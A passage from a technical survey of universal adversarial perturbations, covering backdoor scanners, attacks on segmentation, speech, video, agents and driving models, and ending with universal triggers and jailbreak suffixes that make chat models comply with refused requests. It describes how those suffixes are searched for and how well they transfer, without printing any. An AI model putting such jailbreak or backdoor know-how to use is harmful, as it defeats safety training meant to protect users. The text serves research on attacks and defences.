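If a backdoor is a shortcut to one label, a universal attack should find it quickly. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to scan for backdoors. For each label, it runs a targeted version of the iterative algorithm on 300 to 500 clean images. It then starts a search from the result, like that of Neural Cleanse, which normally starts from a random pattern. In one tampered network, the final pattern for the backdoored label had a size of 4.5, compared with an average of 53.8 for the other labels.

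The table counts the networks that each scanner reported as backdoored.

| Dataset and planted trigger | Clean networks, Universal Soldier | Tampered networks, Universal Soldier | Tampered networks, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0 of 50 | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), small square | 0 of 50 | 98 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-16), small square | 0 of 15 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
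| CIFAR-10 (VGG-16), "latent" backdoor | – | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG-16), trigger that varies with the image | – | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, small square | Not tested | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Traffic signs, small square | 3 of 15 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Universal Soldier improves most on Neural Cleanse for triggers that vary with the image, where Neural Cleanse found nothing. The two methods perform similarly on ordinary square triggers, and Universal Soldier does worse on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse result to the small number of images, since Universal Soldier used 300, fewer than ten for each of the 43 signs, while Neural Cleanse used the whole training set.

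All the false alarms come from the traffic signs, the only dataset with more than ten labels. Neural Cleanse also flagged 3 of the 15 clean networks there. With more labels, it is more likely that one is unusually easy to reach, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some classes have features strong enough to yield a pattern as small as a trigger. They tested no clean networks on ImageNet pictures, where Tao and colleagues found their 22 by 22 patch, so their experiments don't measure the false-alarm rate where it matters most.

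To save time, they propose computing the universal perturbations once and reusing them on networks of similar design. This fits poorly with their argument, because a perturbation computed on another network can't contain the shortcut that an attacker built into this one. The second search would have to find that shortcut unaided.

Universal perturbations can also detect individual inputs that carry a backdoor trigger. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) computes a universal perturbation from 300 clean images and adds it to each input image. This usually changes the label of a clean image, while an image with a trigger keeps the attacker's label. The test also flags every clean image whose label doesn't change, which is one in twenty at a fooling rate of 95%.

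### Universal perturbations as triggers

Researchers have also used universal perturbations as triggers in clean-label backdoor attacks. In these attacks the poisoned training images keep their correct labels, so a person who checks the dataset sees nothing wrong. However, a network can learn such images from their ordinary content and ignore the trigger. Universal perturbations aimed at the correct label are useful triggers because the network already tends to associate them with that label. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) lists other uses of universal perturbations as triggers in work on model compression, model extraction and image generators.

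Wang and Zhao propose that a genuine backdoor trigger should have almost no effect on an untampered network. They applied this test to ADBA, a published attack on knowledge distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one). On clean CIFAR-10 networks, the ADBA trigger alone sent between 85% and 97% of images to the target label, so most of the attack's success came from the trigger acting as a universal perturbation. Tampering with the large network raised the rate only from 94.4% to 97.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 90.6% to 73.8%.

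On a set of 50 ImageNet classes, the same attack produced a trigger that succeeded on only about 1% of images in clean networks, so it counts as genuine under the proposed test. But targeted universal perturbations also rarely transfer between families of networks, as in the sea lion experiment. A pattern that works on a suspect network and fails on a clean one could therefore be either a planted trigger or a universal perturbation that doesn't transfer.

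### A correlation in the data

The definition by cause also has a hard case. Tao and colleagues found that adding the single word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a normally trained sentiment classifier's verdict from positive to negative, and they report a 90% success rate on two test sets. They don't explain why this word works. Reviews mentioning the website Rotten Tomatoes may have been more often negative in the training data, which may have led the classifier to treat the word as evidence of a bad film.

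Suppose a photographer's camera leaves a small mark in the corner of every picture, and nearly all of these pictures show boats. A network trained on them may learn that the mark means "boat". If an attacker instead stamps the same mark on the same pictures, without changing any labels, the dataset is identical, so the same training procedure produces the same network. No one can tell from the weights whether the mark is a backdoor trigger or an accident.

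Trying a pattern from a suspect network on other networks can help distinguish a backdoor trigger from a universal perturbation, but it doesn't settle the question. The table lists the results to expect.

| Why the pattern works on the suspect network | Another network trained on the same data | A network trained on independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Many networks learn similar features for the task | Often works | Often works |
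| An accidental correlation in the data | Works | Fails |
| Poisoned data | Works | Fails |
| Tampering with the weights | Fails | Fails |
| A quirk of this one network | Fails | Fails |

The accident has the same entries as the poisoned data, and tampered weights have the same entries as a quirk of one network. An investigator would need the training records to tell either pair apart. An owner who only wants a safe model may not care about the difference, because a stranger who discovers the word "tomatoes" can exploit it as easily as someone who planted it.

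### Looking inside the network

The remaining option is to look for traces of planted triggers in a network's internal activations. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much more they responded to stamped images than to clean ones. When the researchers switched off all but the top 1%, the backdoor still worked. These top neurons were 4 to 12 times as active on images with the planted trigger as on clean images, and 3.5 to 7 times as active on images with the reconstructed trigger.

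Recent work measures the same effect as trigger-activated change, the difference between a network's activations on an input with and without the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses this measure to investigate whether different backdoors with the same purpose share internal mechanisms in language models. If they do, a defender could plant a known backdoor and use it to interfere with an unknown one. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) uses the measure to remove backdoors.

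A large change in activations doesn't distinguish a backdoor trigger from a universal perturbation. Mopuri, Sun and their colleagues found that universal perturbations also strongly change the late features of clean networks and tend to make a few neurons dominate a layer. So a backdoor isn't distinctive just because it acts through 1% of the neurons.

Which neurons a pattern uses may matter more. Fine-pruning, a defence against planted backdoors, removes the neurons that are least active on clean images and then briefly retrains the network, on the theory that backdoors rely on neurons that clean images barely activate. Tao and colleagues report that it hardly affects natural backdoors, which they attribute to features the network also uses for ordinary images. Another defence, STRIP, blends each input with many clean images and rejects it if the predictions hardly vary. It let through less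 than 20% of inputs carrying natural patch triggers aimed at all images on only 3 of 20 networks.

Retraining against freshly computed triggers works better. It cut the success rate of natural patches on a CIFAR-10 network from 95.0% to 26.9%, while accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Style changes still succeeded 73.3% of the time after the same retraining.

These results suggest that a planted trigger works through neurons that ordinary images rarely use, while a natural one works through neurons they use heavily. This difference probably holds for simple triggers such as white squares. It is less certain for newer ones, because attackers have developed methods that also hide a trigger in the network's internal features, as the 2025 work on trigger-activated changes notes. Pruning is also an imprecise test. When Wang and colleagues pruned their traffic-sign network, its performance on ordinary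 images dropped rapidly even though it had a planted backdoor.

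## Segmentation, detection, speech and video

Nearly all the networks discussed so far output a single label, so "fooled" has meant that the label changed. But a segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, a speech recogniser outputs a sentence, and a driving network outputs a steering angle. Almost any perturbation changes such an output at least slightly, so counting every change as fooling would give a fooling rate near 100% even for random noise.

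Researchers therefore measure how much the output changes. If D is a distance between two outputs and t is a threshold, the second condition of the definition becomes

P_{x∼μ}( D( f(x), f(x + v) ) > t ) ≥ 1 − δ

For a classifier, D is 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise, which gives the original condition. For other outputs, D and t determine how much an attack must change the output to succeed, so success rates in speech and segmentation are not comparable. Some papers drop the threshold and report the average of D.

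### A fixed street scene

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, attacked FCN-8s, a segmentation network built on VGG-16. They used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which each pixel belongs to one of 19 classes, such as road, building or person. The attacker first writes down a complete target, with a class y_ij for every pixel, and then minimises the average loss over the set of pixels I:

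J(x + v) = (1/|I|) Σ_{(i,j)} ℓ( f(x + v)_ij , y_ij )

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss for one pixel. At 1024 by 512 pixels, one vector v has to control 524,288 predictions. Neighbouring predictions depend on overlapping parts of the image, so the attacker can't adjust them separately. It was therefore not obvious that a universal perturbation would exist.

The gradients for different pixels can also point in opposite directions, so Metzen and colleagues set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gives its target class a probability above 0.75. The small-batch attacks on classifiers also clamp the loss.

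For every input, their first target was the segmentation of the same unrelated street scene. They computed v from 2,975 training images, then measured the share of pixels in 500 unseen images that received the target's class.

| ℓ∞ budget | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with the target's class | 60.9% | 80.3% | 91.0% | 96.3% |

Street scenes tend to have road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so an unperturbed image would already match the target on some pixels. The paper doesn't report how many, so the rates overstate the effect of v by an unknown amount. The pictures are clearer evidence, because at a budget of 10 the network outputs nearly the same false scene for unrelated photographs.

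The perturbation contains visible traces of the target scene, with mostly horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings and fences. When given only the perturbation, the network outputs something close to the target, much as classifiers do.

The targeted effect did not carry over to another network. Segmentation papers usually score a prediction by intersection over union (IoU), averaged over classes. For each class, IoU is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the reference assign to the class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The perturbation lowered the IoU of a second network, PSPNet, from 75.8% to 8.8%, but PSPNet's output had an IoU of only 9.5% with the attacker's false scene. The sea lion perturbations also changed labels on other networks without producing the chosen one.

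### Removing the pedestrians

In their second attack, Metzen and colleagues tried to hide every pedestrian and leave the rest of the segmentation alone, because an unchanging false scene would soon look wrong to anyone watching the output of a moving car's network. The target for each training image is the network's own prediction, except that each pedestrian pixel takes the class of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel.

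Pedestrians cover few pixels, so an unweighted average of the loss over all pixels mostly measures whether the background stays unchanged. The attack therefore multiplies the loss on pedestrian pixels by ω and the loss on all other pixels by 1 − ω. At ω = 0.9999, one pedestrian pixel counts as much as 9,999 background pixels.

| Weight ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
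| Unweighted | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

These results are for unseen images with a budget of 10. The attack changes the predicted labels of 14% of the background, about 70,000 pixels per image, and Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the output would probably become suspicious. On the training images the attack hid all the pedestrian pixels, so the 8% it failed to hide on unseen images comes from overfitting. To reduce overfitting, they built v by repeating one 512 by 512 pattern, which leaves fewer numbers to fit. Smaller patterns hid more pedestrians but damaged more of the background.

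### The Segment Anything model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a point on an object or a box around it, and returns a mask that covers the object. It does not use class labels. An attacker knows neither the image nor the prompt in advance, so the same v has to work for most images and prompts.

According to *SAM Meets UAP* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the usual attack, which is built around the images, seems to work on the Segment Anything Model when it computes a perturbation for each image separately, but not when one perturbation has to work for all of them. The paper instead uses contrastive learning, which adjusts the perturbation so that its features inside the network become similar to those of an altered copy of itself and different from stored features of ordinary images. This fits the view that a universal perturbation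 acts as a signal of its own.

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, kept the images and changed the loss. For each pixel, SAM outputs a number that is positive inside the object and negative outside. DarkSAM computes v in three steps:

1. For each training image, give SAM ten random prompts and merge the masks into one that covers the main objects.
2. Push the output towards −1 wherever SAM currently sees an object and towards +1 everywhere else.
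3. Add a smaller term that rewards changes to the image's fine texture and penalises changes to its broad shapes.

The attacker needs SAM's published weights and 100 images, which need not resemble the user's. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255 and single-point prompts, Zhou and colleagues measured the following IoU between SAM's masks and the correct ones on 2,000 test images per dataset. The last column gives the best result among five other methods adapted to the universal setting.

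| Dataset | IoU, clean | IoU, DarkSAM | Drop, DarkSAM | Drop, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 65.4% | 0.4% | 65.0 points | 4.9 points |
| MS-COCO | 62.8% | 1.2% | 61.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Cityscapes | 50.7% | 0.1% | 50.6 points | 13.2 points |
| SA-1B (SAM's training data) | 77.2% | 0.1% | 77.1 points | 10.0 points |

Zhou and colleagues call the drop in IoU the attack success rate. This drop can't exceed the clean IoU, so 50.6 on Cityscapes is an almost complete success, although it is the lowest figure in its column. It also doesn't show how the masks failed, because an empty mask and an inverted one, which covers everything except the object, both have an IoU of zero. The loss in step 2 is designed to produce inverted masks, but the masks in the sample pictures are nearly empty.

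The perturbation generalises only partly across prompts. Perturbations computed with box prompts still lowered the IoU by 46 to 66 points on average when users gave point prompts instead. Those computed with point prompts lowered it by 22 to 54 points when users gave box prompts, which contain more information about the object.

### Object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. An empty list is a legitimate answer, so an attacker who wants to hide everything has the same target for every image. A typical detector scores thousands of candidate boxes and reports those whose score s_i exceeds a threshold c. A natural loss for suppressing all of them is

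E_x [ Σ_i max( s_i(x + v) − c, 0 ) ]

Candidates already below the threshold contribute nothing, so the attack concentrates on the boxes that the detector would still report.

Average precision, the standard score for detectors, is a poor measure of how well a perturbation hides objects. It combines the share of real objects found with the share of reported boxes that are correct, so an attack that adds hundreds of false boxes lowers it even if the detector still finds every real object. The share of real objects that no reported box covers is a more direct measure.

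The success rate also depends on what is counted. If a detector misses nine of the ten people in every picture, the attack has hidden 90% of the people, but the detector still finds someone in every picture. The 92% reported by Metzen and colleagues is an average over pixels, so one person close to the camera counts as much as many distant ones, and the pixels still classified as people might be enough for a braking system to react.

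### Speech recognition

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser. They measured damage by the character error rate, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the original transcription into the new one, divided by the length of the original. Changing "test sentence" to "test sentense" takes one edit in 13 characters, a rate of 0.08, and a reader can still understand the text. They counted an attack as successful only if the rate was above 0.5.

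Their method adapts the iterative algorithm of 2016. DeepFool can't compute the per-input pushes here, because a recogniser makes a decision for every short slice of the recording and has no single nearest boundary. For each recording x, they instead look for an extra vector r that minimises

c‖r‖₂² − CTC( f(x + v + r), C(x) )

C(x) is the original transcription. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the slice-by-slice character sequences that spell it. Raising this loss makes the original transcription unlikely, whatever the timing of its characters. The search takes small gradient steps and stops when the character error rate passes 0.5.

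The perturbation v was computed from 5,000 recordings and tested on unseen ones. The table also shows the effect of the same v on a second recogniser, based on the WaveNet architecture. Loudness here means the perturbation's peak relative to the peak of the speech.

| Largest change per sample | Peak relative to speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −38 dB (1.2%) | 72.5% | 27.0% |
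| 200 | −36 dB (1.6%) | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| 300 | −32 dB (2.4%) | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| 400 | −30 dB (3.2%) | 88.2% | 63.3% |

At the third budget, the average character error rate on DeepSpeech was 1.11. A rate above 1 means the new transcription needs more edits than the original has characters, so the recogniser must be adding text as well as losing it. The attacker doesn't choose that text, but *DUAP* (2026) describes later universal perturbations that force a particular transcription, and proposes one that also attacks speaker recognition, the identification of a person by voice.

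### Silencing Whisper

Whisper, a family of speech models from OpenAI, writes its transcription one piece at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound a that makes the model produce this marker first, so that the transcription is empty. They place the sound before the speech instead of adding it on top. With a ⊕ x for the sound followed by recording x, they maximise

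Π_j P( first output is the end marker | a ⊕ x_j ) subject to ‖a‖_∞ ≤ 0.02

The added sound lasts 0.64 seconds, and a limit keeps its power below that of typical speech. The limit applies only to the added sound because the recording itself is unchanged. Raina and colleagues think it probably sounds like static.

A separate sound was computed for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest up to "medium", using English audiobooks. On unseen audiobook recordings, between 97.8% and 99.7% of transcriptions were empty. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The success rate was above 92% on each of the other sources, which were television broadcasts, talks and crowdsourced recordings.

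The sound is much less reliable when Whisper translates foreign speech into English.

| Model | English transcription | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

This test changes both the language and the task, so it doesn't show which of them weakens the attack. The larger models usually resist it better. Raina and colleagues expect that a sound computed for one Whisper model will not transfer directly to another, because the models represent the end marker differently. However, an attacker can compute one sound for several known models.

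The attack also fails more often on long recordings. For the medium model, the recordings it failed to silence had 43 words on average, compared with 17 for the rest, though it still cut their transcriptions to an average of 25 words. Whisper processes long audio in 30-second windows, so a single sound at the start of an hour-long recording would presumably affect only the beginning.

### Unknown starting points

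An attacker knows where each number of v will land on a photograph because its edges are fixed, but speech and video arrive as streams. The perturbation for DeepSpeech is 150,000 samples long, about nine seconds. Neekhara and colleagues start it at the beginning of the recording, cut it off if the recording is shorter, and pad it with silence if the recording is longer. About two thirds of a 30-second recording would therefore be unperturbed. An attacker in the same room as the speaker would also have to guess when the sentence begins.

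To remove the need for alignment, the attacker can average the loss over starting points as well as inputs:

min_v E_{x,s} [ ℓ( x + S_s v ) ] subject to ‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

S_s delays the perturbation by s. Raina and colleagues mention AdvPulse, a 2020 attack that uses sounds shorter than a second and needs no synchronisation. Their own sound plays before the speech, so it doesn't have to be synchronised with the words, but the attacker has to know when the recording starts.

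In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) attacked C3D, a network that names the activity in a 16-frame clip. A live system cuts the video stream into such clips, and an attacker can't tell where each one begins. They found that a 16-frame universal perturbation succeeds much less often when it is out of step with the clips, although universal perturbations for images keep some of their effect when shifted.

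Li and colleagues' solution is a circular perturbation, a sequence of 16 frames, p_1 to p_16, that plays in a loop. A clip that begins at the fifth frame of the loop receives p_5, …, p_16, p_1, …, p_4. Every clip receives one of 16 rotations of the same sequence, so the attack has to succeed on only those 16 cases. The loop can also run for as long as the video does. They train a generator to produce the sequence, with the rotation built into the training.

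The loss lowers the probability of the correct label for one chosen activity and preserves the labels of the others, as in the class-restricted attacks on images. Li and colleagues report misclassification rates above 80% for the chosen activities on two datasets, one of everyday actions and sports and one of hand gestures, while accuracy on the other activities stayed relatively high.

They also tried adding the same pattern to every frame. All 16 rotations of such a sequence are identical, so alignment no longer matters, but the attack can no longer use motion. It worked well on some videos and not on others.

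### Captions, agents and steering

*CaptionFool* tries to make an image-captioning model produce a chosen caption, such as "a picture of a balloon". The attack minimises the model's ordinary training loss for that caption, averaged over 20 photographs. BLIP, a 2022 captioning model, divides each picture into 577 patches, and the attack changes only a few of them. It finds the patches that receive the most attention from the model in each photograph and selects those that recur most often.

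With seven patches, which cover about 1.2% of the image, the reported success rate is 94 to 96%. Rates for individual words range from 86% for "dough" to 98% for "pillow", and with three patches "dough" succeeded only 24% of the time. The test set has 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points. The attack doesn't limit how much a pixel can change, so, like adversarial patches, it doesn't meet the first condition of the definition. A variant that spreads its changes over the image must alter 25 to 35% of the pixels.

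For an agent that plays a game or controls a robot, a single wrong action may not matter, so the natural measure of an attack is the reward the agent collects over a whole episode. An attacker can't differentiate the game, so UAP-RL (2022), the universal attack in the comparison below, looks for one fixed pattern that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible on average. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested UAP-RL on DreamerV3, an agent that keeps a memory of earlier frames, with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, more than twice the usual one.

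| Task | No attack | One fixed pattern | Best of four earlier per-frame attacks | CIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (simulated body) | 952 | 731 | 773 | 704 |
| Pong | 21 | 18 | 7 | 3 |
| Crafter (survival game) | 10.1 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

The fixed pattern matches or beats the earlier per-frame attacks on two of the three tasks, although it needs no computation while the agent is running. On Pong it has little effect. The score there is points won minus points lost, so an agent scoring 18 is still winning easily. Each figure averages only five episodes, one per random seed.

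CIVA changes at every frame and lies between the two kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues first compute 600 per-frame perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future reward. They then extract 32 directions that account for most of these perturbations, and the attack chooses only how to mix them at each frame. In the walking task, the extracted directions reduced the reward by 26.1%, compared with 6.9% for 32 random directions. This agent therefore has shared directions too, and the attack's strength depends on which directions it uses.

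When a driving network outputs numbers instead of classes, fooling it has to be defined by a threshold. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) call a perturbation universal if it changes the output by more than a fixed amount on most images. They combine steering and acceleration errors in one loss and adjust the two weights during the search so that neither error is neglected. The method produced a steering error above 3.5° on 96.3% of images.

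That figure can hardly apply equally to all three driving models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The average steering error was 29.2° and 25.6° for two of them but 3.54° for the third, a transformer, which is barely above the threshold. The perturbations are also universal only in a narrow sense, because each is computed for a single driving video. It has to work on the frames of one scene, such as a car stopping for a pedestrian, and not on driving in general.

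### Files, loudspeakers, cameras and vehicles

All these attacks change the numbers in a file or digital stream, which is close to what a real attacker would do to a service that accepts files from strangers. Someone could put the Whisper sound at the start of a hateful recording to get it past an automatic moderator, or at the start of a private one to prevent others from transcribing it. Whisper's weights are public, so an attacker has full access to the same model as any service that runs it unchanged. The Whisper result is therefore the most direct evidence here of a weakness in deployed systems. A service could defend itself by transcribing each recording with several different models, but Raina and colleagues consider that expensive and uncommon.

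SAM's weights are also public. There is less evidence that universal attacks work on services with private models, but the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes one on image search that also worked on Google Images.

The video and agent attacks need access to the live stream between the camera and the network. Li and colleagues assume an intruder on the connection or malware on the device. An attacker with that much control could also replace the video altogether, but with a faint perturbation, a guard watching the same stream still sees what is happening.

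A loudspeaker makes the problem harder. The microphone records something like

y = h_1 ∗ x + h_2 ∗ v + n

where x is the speech, h_1 and h_2 describe how the equipment and the room alter each sound on its way, ∗ is the operation that applies this alteration, and n is background noise. The attacker has to find a v that works for many possible h_2 and n. Neekhara and colleagues tested digital recordings only, and their most successful perturbation is about as much quieter than the speech as the background noise of a quiet room. In a real room, the noise would be about as loud as the attack. Raina and colleagues likewise warn that background noise could spoil a very quiet sound, and they leave recording distance and noise to later work. Earlier attacks did reach recognisers through the air, but with commands that sounded like loud noise to a listener.

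Full-image perturbations are hard to apply through a camera because they have to land on the same pixels in every frame, and a printed object shifts within the frame as the camera moves. An attacker without access to the stream would need something like a transparent film over the lens. Metzen and colleagues say their method does not directly allow a physical attack, because it needs precise control of the digital image. The printed "toaster" sticker did work in front of a camera, but it was a conspicuous patch.

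Zhang, Keung and colleagues compare predictions on recorded and simulated frames, so a wrong steering angle never changes the next frame. None of the driving results come from a moving vehicle, where the error would change the camera's view and the network might correct it or drift further off course. The simulated agents' actions do affect their later inputs, and in that setting a fixed pattern at more than twice the usual budget reduced DreamerV3's reward by between 14 and 30%.

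## Universal triggers and suffixes for language models

Raina and colleagues silenced the speech recogniser Whisper by placing a short sound before each recording, which they left unaltered. Universal attacks on language models similarly put one fixed piece of text before or after whatever the user writes, changing the model's output for most inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, called these texts universal triggers and described them as universal perturbations adapted to discrete inputs. Researchers who study chat models usually call them suffixes, because the text follows the user's request.

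### The definition in text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let t be the attacker's text, and write x ⊕ t for the input x with t attached. The two conditions of the image definition become:

1. t has at most K tokens
2. P_{x∼μ}( f(x ⊕ t) ∈ S(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

S(x) is the set of outputs that count as success on input x. For a text classifier, it may contain a single wrong label. For a chat model, it contains the answers that comply with a request the model would otherwise refuse, so it depends on the request.

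The second condition, that the change fools the model on most inputs, carries over to text almost unchanged, but the first, a limit on the size of the change, is less useful. The limit ξ keeps a photograph looking the same, so a changed label is a mistake. Limiting the number of added words doesn't ensure this, because a reader can see them and a few words can change what a text means. Wallace and colleagues therefore barred sentiment words from some of their searches, since the attack could otherwise have "fooled" a classifier of film reviews by adding "amazing" to a bad review. A rule like this depends on the task and can't be replaced by a single number.

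The search is also different because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, too many to try. The gradient can still estimate which replacements would help, but only roughly, because replacing a token is not a small change.

### Triggers for classifiers and generators

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Placing the same word in front of every positive review lowered its accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 46%. Three words lowered it to 29.1%, and ten words to 13%. Longer triggers thus lower accuracy more, much as larger perturbation budgets do for images.

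They also attacked models for natural language inference, which decide whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. The trigger was a single word in front of the second sentence. The table gives accuracy before and after adding the trigger, averaged over the five best words for each correct answer. The attackers used the gradients of the first model in the table and of one other model, but not those of the second model in the table.

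| Correct answer | Attacked model, clean | Attacked model, with trigger | Held-out model, clean | Held-out model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% | 3.8% | 83.0% | 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% | 78.3% | 85.2% | 65.8% |

Contradictions hold up much better than the rest. Wallace and colleagues link this to known biases in the training data, where some words appear far more often with one answer than with the others. The classifier has learned a real pattern in its dataset, much like the film-review classifier that "tomatoes" misled.

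Triggers have no size limit, so they may change the meaning of the input. Some of the strongest trigger words are negations, and putting a negation in front of "a man is sleeping" arguably changes what the sentence claims. Part of the near-total drop on entailment may therefore come from changes to the correct answer rather than from model errors.

Some models answer questions by selecting part of a paragraph. To attack one, the attackers added a short trigger text containing an answer they had chosen in advance. On "who" questions, the attacked model gave that answer 48.3% of the time, and three other models gave it between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time. On "why" questions, the trigger succeeded more often on one of the other models (49.7%) than on the attacked one (31.6%).

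Their last target was GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. A trigger placed before the user's text made it write racist passages even when that text had nothing to do with race. The search needed only thirty sentences of the kind the attackers wanted and no examples of user text, so it resembles the data-free attacks on image classifiers. A trigger computed for the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 also worked on the 345-million-parameter version.

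### Suffixes for chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched for one suffix that would make a model comply with many such requests. Their objective favored suffixes that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, on the theory that a model that starts this way will usually go on to comply. They summed this objective over 25 requests and, in some runs, over several open models.

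A suffix computed on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, worked on 98% of 100 requests not used in the search. A suffix computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained more heavily to refuse, worked on 84%. Both suffixes therefore meet the definition of universal used for images.

Suffixes computed separately for each request worked on 99% of requests for Vicuna but only 56% for Llama 2. The shared suffix did better on Llama 2, and an attacker could always reuse it for a single request, so the separate searches must have missed suffixes that would have worked. Success rates for attacks on language models depend on the quality of the search as well as on the model, even more than they do for images.

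Zou and colleagues then tried suffixes from open models on five commercial ones, with 388 new requests.

| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | At least one of four suffixes works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column, which people usually quote, doesn't measure universality because a different suffix may succeed on each request, as with the combined rates of Co and colleagues. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous because they count a success if any of eight answers complied. For GPT-4, the paper gives 53.6% in its text but 46.9% in its table.

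These models date from 2023 or earlier, and their developers have since replaced them with several newer generations. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, so even the same models may have received protection against these suffixes. The table shows how early safety training held up against text it had not been prepared for, but it is weak evidence of the rates on current systems.

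### Universal over requests or over models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) repeated the experiment on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, whose title uses "universal" to mean transfer between models. They measured how much adding the trigger increased harmful answers, so the harmful requests a model already answers without it don't inflate the figure.

Triggers computed on the same combinations of open models as in 2023 worked on some other models and failed on others. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase in the rate of harmful answers was zero. Triggers computed on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't work on Llama-2-13B-Chat either, although the two differ mainly in size. Triggers were often weak even on the model they were computed on. Three triggers computed on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised its rate of harmful answers by 4 percentage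 points on average, although the researchers had allowed up to 24 hours of computation for each.

Meade and colleagues' results contradict the 2023 paper less than their title suggests. They reproduced some of its findings, including transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. For open models, the two groups also reported different statistics, as Zou and colleagues plotted the best of three suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged three. If three suffixes succeed on 0%, 0% and 60% of requests, the best is 60% and the average 20%. The best result matters to an attacker, who can keep that suffix and discard the others, while the average shows how reliable the method is.

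Meade and colleagues also judged answers differently, using Llama-Guard, a model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless, because they considered the earlier method of matching set phrases brittle. Phrase matching can count a rambling answer as a successful attack merely because it contains no apology.

The published version of the paper, retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), instead claims that triggers are "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence better.

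On models that had learned to refuse only from example answers, triggers that the search had fitted to 25 requests worked even better on 25 unseen requests from the same collection. They also worked on requests from other collections, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not covered.

Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. They resisted triggers far better than models that had only imitated examples of refusals. One model, which the researchers had trained to imitate Llama-2-7B-Chat, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, close to the original's 0%, but it failed quickly and often when a trigger was added. A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests is therefore poor evidence of robustness, just as high accuracy on clean images is.

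Some of the apparent resistance may be due to limits of the search. Many runs on the preference-optimised models found no working trigger in 24 hours, and Meade and colleagues tested only one attack method. They don't claim that no transferable triggers exist.

### Images aimed at chat models

Some chat models accept pictures as well as text, so an attacker can put the universal part in a picture and keep it fixed while the text of the request varies. Universality here means success across requests rather than across photographs. Unlike text, pixels also allow small gradient steps.

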